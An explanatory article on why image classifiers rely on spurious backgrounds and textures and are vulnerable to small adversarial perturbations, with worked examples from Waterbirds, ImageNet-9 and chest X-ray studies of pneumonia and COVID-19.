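# Spurious correlations and adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers

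## What are dataset bias and adversarial vulnerability?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what it shows, such as "cow" or "car". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images. They can fail in two ways that an ordinary test score does not reveal. The first comes from dataset bias, where the way the training images were collected links a background, colour or other cue to the label, and the classifier learns to rely on that cue. The second is adversarial vulnerability, which means that an attacker can make the classifier give a wrong answer by altering an image very slightly.

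Image classifiers can fail to recognize a familiar object against an unusual background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal". These few photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but controlled experiments with backgrounds suggest the same problem.

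The standard illustration of adversarial vulnerability comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a celebrated 2012 network, had labelled correctly, and computed a small change to the pixels of each. The altered pictures look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one in the published figure "ostrich". The average change, over 64 images, was about 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet is long obsolete, but the problem is still current, as a 2026 paper claims in its title, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

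### What a classifier does and what standard training minimises

A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers. The network that Beery and her colleagues trained took images of 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each image was a list of 268,203 numbers. A classifier is a function from such a list to one of a fixed set of labels. Usually it computes a probability for every label and returns the label with the highest one. The function's output for a given image depends on the network's parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, written together as θ.

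Training means choosing θ. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, a loss ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) measures how bad the classifier's output is. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Standard training adjusts θ in many small steps to make the average loss over the training images as low as possible, and it makes no other demand. (The technical name is empirical risk minimisation.)

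The average loss contains no term for what kind of evidence the classifier uses. As Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, any pattern that predicts the label as well as a tail or a pair of ears lowers the loss just as much.

### What a held-out test set can and cannot show

A network with enough parameters can fit its training images perfectly, so its accuracy on those images is poor evidence of how well it will classify new ones. Developers therefore set some images aside before training and measure accuracy on them afterwards. Accuracy on this held-out test set shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training images, and is a good estimate of its accuracy on further images from the same collection.

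The estimate holds only for that collection. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, Mądry and Kolter identify this as a limitation of the whole framework, because the score is the fraction of mistakes in testing, while the images a classifier receives in use follow a different distribution from the training images. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

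Beery and colleagues measured how much a same-source test can underestimate a classifier's error. They used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the sites. It got 19.06% wrong on pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and 41.04% wrong on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. Both test sets came from the same region and had a similar overall mix of species, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap. A developer who held back images only from the familiar cameras would have reported the lower figure in good faith. *WildIng* (2026), a paper on recognising wildlife across regions, still reports accuracy separately on the two test sets.

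Even within one collection, a classifier can get most images of a rare kind wrong with little effect on its test score, because the score is an average over all the test images. The test images are also ordinary pictures, so the score doesn't measure performance on pictures that someone has altered on purpose. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared classifiers with excellent test scores to a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up only on naturally occurring data.

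### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature is a property of the image that determines the label, such as the shape of a cow. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as the grass behind the cow. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) states this distinction in terms of probability, with the label being independent of the spurious features given the core ones. For example, someone who can already see the cow's shape learns nothing more from the grass about whether the animal is a cow.

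Dataset bias is a pattern in a dataset that results from how the data was collected and does not hold where the classifier is used. Researchers in image recognition had already asked whether their datasets represent the visual world fairly, but later studies of the question build on a 2011 experiment. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. If every dataset had been a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier should have done little better than chance.

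Torralba and Efros named several sources of the bias. Collectors prefer certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search. Photographers tend to frame a given object in similar ways. Different people give the same thing different labels ("grass" or "lawn"). A dataset also has to represent, for example, everything that isn't a car with a small sample, which may be unrepresentative. The bias lowered their car classifiers' scores from an average of 53.4% on test images from the training dataset to 27.5% on images from the other datasets. The score is average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without. These methods predate the rise of deep networks, so the figures don't describe current classifiers.

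Dataset bias includes more than spurious features. For example, one dataset showed cars mostly from the side. The side of a car is part of its real shape, so it isn't a spurious feature, but a classifier that has learned to recognize only side views will still do badly on cars seen from the front.

To study spurious features in a controlled way, researchers sort images into groups, one for each combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird and the background is water or land, which makes four groups. In most images, the background matches the label. Researchers call these images aligned and the rest conflicting. Only 56 of the 4,795 training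 images show a waterbird on land.

After standard training, ResNet50, a common type of network, averaged 97.3% accuracy on the Waterbirds test images. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%, while random guessing would give 50%. The gap was wider on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the spurious feature was gender. Average accuracy there was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Later training methods have raised worst-group accuracy considerably, but papers still report both measures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports both for the same two datasets.

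### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in 2013 and first demonstrated such examples on deep image networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues reached the idea from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), where they attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and detectors of malicious PDF files.

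Who first identified adversarial vulnerability depends on what one counts. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Ilyas and colleagues cite both Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues. Biggio and colleagues pointed to earlier work on evading simpler classifiers, and the subtitle of the 2017 survey *Wild Patterns* dates the rise of adversarial machine learning to ten years earlier.

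Without a limit on the change, the task would be trivial, because anyone can replace a picture of a panda with a picture of something else. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget. It consists of a size, written ε (epsilon), and a norm, which is a rule for measuring how large a change is. Three norms are in common use, and an image of three grey pixels can show how they differ. Suppose an attacker changes the pixel values from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.52, 0.19 and 0.82. The perturbation, written δ, is (0.02, −0.01, 0.02).

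| Norm | Rule | Size of this δ | With ε = 0.03, how far all three pixels can move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Add up the changes, ignoring signs | 0.05 | 0.01 each |
| L2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.03 | about 0.017 each |
| L-infinity | Take the largest single change, ignoring signs | 0.02 | 0.03 each |

With a budget ε of 0.03, the same alteration is therefore too large under L1, exactly at the limit under L2 and well inside it under L-infinity, so a value of ε is meaningful only when the norm is known. Under L1 and L2 an attacker must divide the budget among the pixels, whereas under L-infinity every pixel can change by the full ε, however many others change. The difference grows with the size of the image. A 299×299 colour image has 268,203 values, and a perturbation that changes each of them by ε has an L-infinity size of ε and an L2 size of about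 518ε.

In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda using an L-infinity budget of 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record on the number scale of the network they attacked. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recounts that the network then labeled the image "gibbon" with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues chose so small a budget because a camera or file format discards differences below its own precision, so a sensible classifier should not respond to them.

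A norm only approximates which changes a person would fail to notice. Rotating an image by a degree or two changes many pixel values by a lot but hardly changes how the image looks. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) list small rotations and shifts among the natural alterations that norm budgets do not capture. Most research still uses norms because they are easy to state and compute with.

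### Three losses side by side

Both failures concern a quantity that standard training does not minimise. In the formulas below, 𝔼 is an average over images *x* with their labels *y*, *D* is the distribution those images come from, and *D*<sub>*g*</sub> is the part of *D* that belongs to group *g*.

The average loss is the target of standard training:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x, y)\,]$$

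In words: take the loss on each image and average over all images.

The worst-group loss is the quantity that Sagawa and colleagues use for spurious features:

$$L_{\text{group}}(\theta) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x, y)\,]$$

In words: average the loss within each group separately, then keep the largest of those averages.

The adversarial loss takes the attacker into account:

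$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula averages the loss over all images, with each image altered in whichever permitted way raises its loss the most. The subscript *p* stands for the norm (1, 2 or infinity).

Average loss, worst-group loss and adversarial loss can differ widely on the same data. In a hypothetical set of 100 cow photographs, 95 show cows on grass, each with a loss of 0.1, and 5 show cows on a beach, each with a loss of 2. The average loss is 0.195, which looks low, but the worst-group loss is 2. If an attacker can raise the loss to 3 on every grass photograph and 4 on every beach photograph, the adversarial loss is 3.05.

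A low average loss limits the worst-group loss, but only loosely. Losses are never negative, so a group that makes up a share *s* of the images can have an average loss of at most *L*<sub>avg</sub>/*s*. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, so their average loss can be up to about 86 times the overall average. An overall average of 0.05 would allow a loss of 4.3 in that group, which corresponds to a probability of little more than 1% for the correct label. The average loss sets no such limit on the adversarial loss, which depends on the classifier's output for altered images that the average doesn't include.

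Reducing the average training loss to zero does not solve the problem either. The ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified essentially every training image correctly in all four groups, but only 60.0% of new images in its worst group. The network had fitted the few conflicting training examples without learning enough from them to classify similar new images reliably.

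Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues conclude from adversarial examples that training solves the problem its designers specified, while people expect the classifier to have solved a different one. The same applies to spurious features. Adversarial training changes the specified problem by fitting the classifier to images that are attacked afresh at each step, so that it learns to withstand the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as minimising the adversarial loss instead of the average loss.

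## How does an image classifier come to rely on the background?

Photographs of the same kind of object tend to share a setting. Researchers have trained and tested many of the classifiers described below on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson note in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that most of ImageNet's butterfly images also show flowers, and most of its images of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the catch. A classifier trained in the standard way can therefore learn to treat flowers as evidence for "butterfly", just as classifiers have learned to treat hospital-specific metal tokens in X-ray scans as evidence for pneumonia.

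How much a classifier relies on a background cue depends on how well the cue predicts the label in the training data and how easily the network can extract it from the pixels.

### When following the background is the best strategy

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and the two are equally common in the training data. It can use the animal's shape, which it reads correctly 90% of the time, and the background (grass for cows, sand for camels), which matches the animal 95% of the time. For both cows and camels, the classifier is equally likely to misread the shape whether or not the background matches.

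The best way to combine independent cues is to weight each one by its log-odds, where *p* is the probability that the cue is right:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A cue's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the cue is right to the chance that it is wrong. The shape cue gets a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and the background gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Each cue adds its weight to the animal it points to, and the classifier picks the animal with the larger total. When the cues disagree, the classifier always follows the background because its weight is larger, so the shape affects only how confident the classifier is.

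Counting 1,000 photographs gives the same result:

| | Shape read correctly | Shape misread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the animal (aligned) | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Background does not match (conflicting) | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The cues disagree in 140 photographs. The background is right in 95 of these and the shape in 45. A classifier that follows the background therefore scores 95% on average, with 100% on aligned images and 0% on conflicting ones. A classifier that uses only the shape scores 90% on both kinds. It would look worse on any held-out test set from the same source, even though it gets 45 of the 50 conflicting images right.

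If the classifier could read the shape correctly 97% of the time, the shape's weight would rise to 3.48 and outweigh the background's. The classifier would then be 97% accurate on both aligned and conflicting images. The background would still affect its confidence, which would be 99.8% when the cues agree and 63% when they conflict. In practice, the background could also still decide some answers, because some photographs are less clear than others. If the classifier could read the shapes in a group of blurred or half-hidden animals correctly only 80% of the time, the shape's weight for that group would be 1.39, and the background would again outweigh it.

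So a classifier that learned the original data perfectly would still rely on the background. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because the 90% and the 95% would stay the same.

### Simplicity bias

A classifier should rely on the core feature whenever that feature predicts the label better than the spurious one, but neural networks often don't. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the tendency of standard training to produce networks that rely on simple features.

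Testing the idea required an exact definition of "simple". The experiments used synthetic data in which each example is a list of numbers and each number is a feature. In the simplest kind of feature, one label has only positive values and the other only negative values, so a single threshold separates them. In a more complex kind, the two labels alternate across five or seven bands of values, so separating them takes four or six thresholds.

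In one dataset, each example had one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features, and each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which removed its information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

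In the next dataset, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of several seven-band features was right 100% of the time. A learner that weighted cues by their log-odds would have ignored the simple feature. Networks of six different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, but about 50% once Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. The networks relied on the easier cue even though a seven-band feature would have made them about five points more accurate.

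Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images. Each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and randomising the photographs had no effect on their output. One of these networks, trained on the photographs without the digits, reached 95.4% accuracy.

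They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Training raises the weight on a simple feature to roughly √*d* times the weight on a three-band feature, where *d* is the number of inputs. The weight on the three-band feature barely changes from its starting value.

Extending the findings on digits to backgrounds requires a further step. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious features are simple, but their definition of simplicity applies only to data they built themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition and use it to establish simplicity bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

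Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks often learn the complex feature even when they appear to ignore it. They trained networks on similar two-part images but varied how often the digit matched the label. When it always matched, the networks relied on the digit and got every image in the worst group wrong. When it matched 99% or 95% of the time, the networks also learned the lower picture, and a simple classifier fitted to their internal features could recover the correct label almost as accurately as a network trained without the digits. Even when the digit had always matched, this worked well in two of the three datasets, but it failed with photographs of cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than the digits. In most of these cases, the network had learned the complex feature but given it too little weight, which is why retraining only the last layer can help.

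### Predictivity and availability

A feature can also be easy to use because it is large or repeated many times. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Researchers generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the researchers could set the shortcut to do so anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time. They spread both numbers over 100 inputs and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to those inputs. After training a network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features' values.

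Their measure, shortcut bias, is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the statistically optimal classifier's reliance on it. The subtraction matters because even the optimal classifier may make some use of a spurious feature, as with the cows and camels.

When the core feature and the shortcut were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it predicted the label less well. In one series of tests, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, adding layers increased this bias. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

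Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Write *a* for a feature's amplification and μ for half the distance between the averages of the two labels on that feature. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\,\mu_{\text{shortcut}} > a_{\text{core}}\,\mu_{\text{core}}$$

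The feature with the larger product of strength and separation has more influence. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. According to the formula, amplifying the less accurate feature by a factor of about 1.24 would reverse their order. The derivation relies on several simplifications, so 1.24 illustrates the trade-off and isn't a threshold for real networks.

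The same thing happened with pictures that each contained a square, whose colour was the core feature, and a circle, whose colour was the shortcut. ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, relied more on the circle as the circle became larger relative to the square. When the circle was four times the square's size, the model relied on it too much even if its colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, which may be part of the reason classifiers rely on backgrounds.

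However, predictivity and availability are partly linked. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut was more available when it correlated more strongly with the true label. A stronger correlation may therefore make a cue both more informative and easier for the network to use.

### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset makes it possible to test these ideas on photographs. Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from a collection called Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 and the backgrounds from a collection of scenes called Places. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. Of 3,682 landbirds, 3,498 are on land and 184 on water. Of 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 are on water and 56 on land. (Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers with the two bird types exchanged, but Sagawa and colleagues state that the group of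 56 is waterbirds on land.)

Kirichenko and colleagues built versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, and trained a ResNet50 on each. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4% as that share rose. When they tested the same networks on birds against a plain grey background, all three scored about 94% in the worst group, so even the network trained only on matching backgrounds could recognise the birds.

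Hermann and colleagues tested whether classifiers rely on the background more than the data justifies. They set the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet18's accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted dropped much more than an optimal classifier's. Accuracy on these images improved when they made the background smaller, removed patches of it or took away its colour. This supports the view that the background's availability adds to its influence.

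Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, by more than three to one overall and by 62 to 1 on land backgrounds. A classifier that recognized both types equally accurately from the bird alone would need an accuracy above 98.4% before its best guess for a waterbird on land became "waterbird". For a landbird on water, the ratio against it is only 5.7 to 1, so the threshold is about 85%. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* identifies the landbird majority as another shortcut.

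A recent result fits this calculation. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, report the accuracy of an ordinary classifier in each group, as a baseline for their own method:

| Group | Images in the standard training set | Baseline accuracy, Gowda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 95.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 77.0% |
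| Landbird on water | 184 | 40.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 12.5% |

The worst-group accuracy of 12.5% is far below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported and the 73.8% in Kirichenko and colleagues' version. Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how researchers train the network. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. One would expect this if the network learns the background first and the birds later.

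### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

In Waterbirds, the strength of the correlation between background and label was set by design. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measures how much classifiers rely on the naturally occurring backgrounds in ordinary photographs. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, combines 370 ImageNet categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

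Xiao and colleagues cut the objects out of the photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version of the test set, the new background comes from a random image of the same class, and in another, from an image of a random class. The background gap is the accuracy on the first version minus the accuracy on the second. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the effect of those traces largely cancels out, unlike in a comparison with the original photographs. A further version removes the object and fills the hole with a repeated strip of the surrounding background.

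The results for ResNet50 show how much the training data matters:

| Training images | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
| Only ImageNet images from the nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

Random guessing would score 11%. Across all the models Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

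The researchers could not explain why training on all of ImageNet narrowed the gap. The amount of data doesn't seem to be the reason, since the gap stayed almost the same when they increased the training set sixteenfold. Training on 144 narrow categories instead of nine broad ones reduced it by only 2.3 points. Training on images with random backgrounds nearly removed the gap, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. This agrees with the cow and camel example, in which the correlation mattered rather than the number of photographs.

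A particular background can also mislead a classifier more than an average gap shows. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made a ResNet50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

More accurate models were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but their background gaps tended to be smaller. Their higher accuracy on ordinary tests therefore did not come only from heavier use of the background. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, so better protection in one respect does not always help in others.

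Classifiers can also rely too much on a property of the object itself, such as its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one class with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer was one of these two classes, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet50 chose it 22.1% of the time. A ResNet50 trained on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture uninformative, chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training images.

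### Measurements from 2026

Most background tests compare only matching and mismatching scenes. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured what happens as the mismatch grows. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes and pasted in objects from 918 classes, producing about 954,000 test images. For each background, they ranked the pasted objects by how far their class was from the original object's class. They calculated this distance from the final-layer weights of ten existing classifiers, where similar classes lie close together.

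All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested became less accurate as the distance increased, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant, with an average drop of 14.5. After the researchers allowed for the objects' size and position and for differences in difficulty between individual backgrounds and cut-outs, the average drop was 9.9 points. The study is recent, but its newest models come from papers published in 2023.

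When the object was removed and only the background remained, six representative models still identified the object's exact class, out of ImageNet's 1,000, 13.3% of the time on average.

The steady decline in accuracy depends on how one measures distance. It appeared with several measures based on visual classification, but distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words or from CLIP's text component gave different curves. The trend also varied by background. Accuracy mostly fell with distance for natural scenes, but it rose for some backgrounds, more often human settings such as rooms and roads. Bersch and colleagues could not establish why.

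They also examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines the evidence from them. In some of its errors, many patches supported the correct class but the final answer was still wrong. The correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the first and second choices corrected 4,277 such errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. It raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points, though they tested it on the same images they had used to choose it. This resembles Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a network can learn the core feature and give it too little weight. But in most of the extra errors on more distant backgrounds, few patches supported the correct class at all, so changing how the network combines its evidence would probably not correct them.

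## Why does dataset bias often surface only after deployment?

A held-out test set comes from the same collection as the training images, so it has the same bias, and a classifier that relies on the background still scores well. The bias surfaces when the classifier is applied to images in which the background matches the label less often.

### How the mix of images determines the score

Write *q* for the share of aligned images in a set. The accuracy on the whole set is

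$$\text{accuracy} = q\,A_{\text{aligned}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{conflicting}}$$

In words: multiply the accuracy on aligned images by their share, do the same for conflicting images, and add the two.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 98% of aligned images and 60% of conflicting ones. On a test set in which 95% of the images are aligned, its accuracy is 96.1%. After deployment, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 79% if half of the images are aligned, and to 63.8% if only 10% are.

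A larger test set from the same source doesn't help. With 1,000 test images, the score would usually land within about 1.2 points of 96.1%, and with 100,000 images within about 0.12 points. The extra images only make the estimate more precise, and they contain no information about how often background and label will agree elsewhere.

In a test set of 1,000 images, the classifier makes 19 errors on the 950 aligned images and 20 on the 50 conflicting ones, so 5% of the images account for just over half of the errors. But to see this pattern, a developer would have to know which feature to sort the errors by, so researchers have developed audits to find bias earlier.

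As with the cows and camels, the wrong classifier can also score higher on the test. A classifier that ignored the background and got 95% of both kinds of image right would score lower on this test, 95% against 96.1%, but it would be the more accurate of the two in use if fewer than about 92% of images were aligned.

In the extreme case, every image in the collection is aligned, so the test contains no conflicting images. The classifier then scores 98% on the test, however badly it would do on them. Some medical datasets are almost entirely aligned.

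The formula holds the two accuracies fixed and changes only the mix. In practice, a new site often also has different equipment, lighting and cases. Field studies therefore measure a combined effect, and researchers need further experiments to work out how much of it comes from spurious features.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted cases where the radiologist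 mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing, and no NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both training and test data. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

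| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on data from a single hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital than at its own. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

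The network trained on both hospitals had by far the highest pooled score, 0.931, mainly because it could tell the hospitals apart. Within each hospital, it was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same pooled test.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The network used the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but covering them would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions in a sample of NIH images were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

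To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the misleading score, the researchers assembled five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
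|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks' order on the pooled test is the reverse of their order in Indiana, so a developer who chose the network with the highest pooled score would have got the one that did worst on outside patients. The Indiana figures have wide margins of error (0.552 to 0.730 for the last row), so the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. The gap between the pooled test and Indiana was statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

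Training and testing at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive kept the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

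### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. They often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another. Any feature that distinguished the sources then matched the label in every image, so the test set had no images in which the two conflicted.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset. It had 408 positive X-rays, collected from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in Spain's Valencia region, and expected it to have fewer spurious correlations because its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

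Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from their own source, but DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. Even in the Spanish dataset, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive images from several, and the two groups were taken in different periods.

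Simpler networks had the same gap, which suggests that excess complexity did not cause the drop. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. This checked whether the two sources meant different things by "positive", since a patient can test positive for the virus and still have a normal X-ray.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images directly. X-rays carry small markers that identify the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between two images, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the patient without the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is a single pair, but it confirms that a medically meaningless detail could greatly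 change the network's estimate.

Testing at another hospital can also fail to reveal a spurious feature. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. Zech and colleagues had described a similar risk with chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube will do well at any hospital, but it may miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

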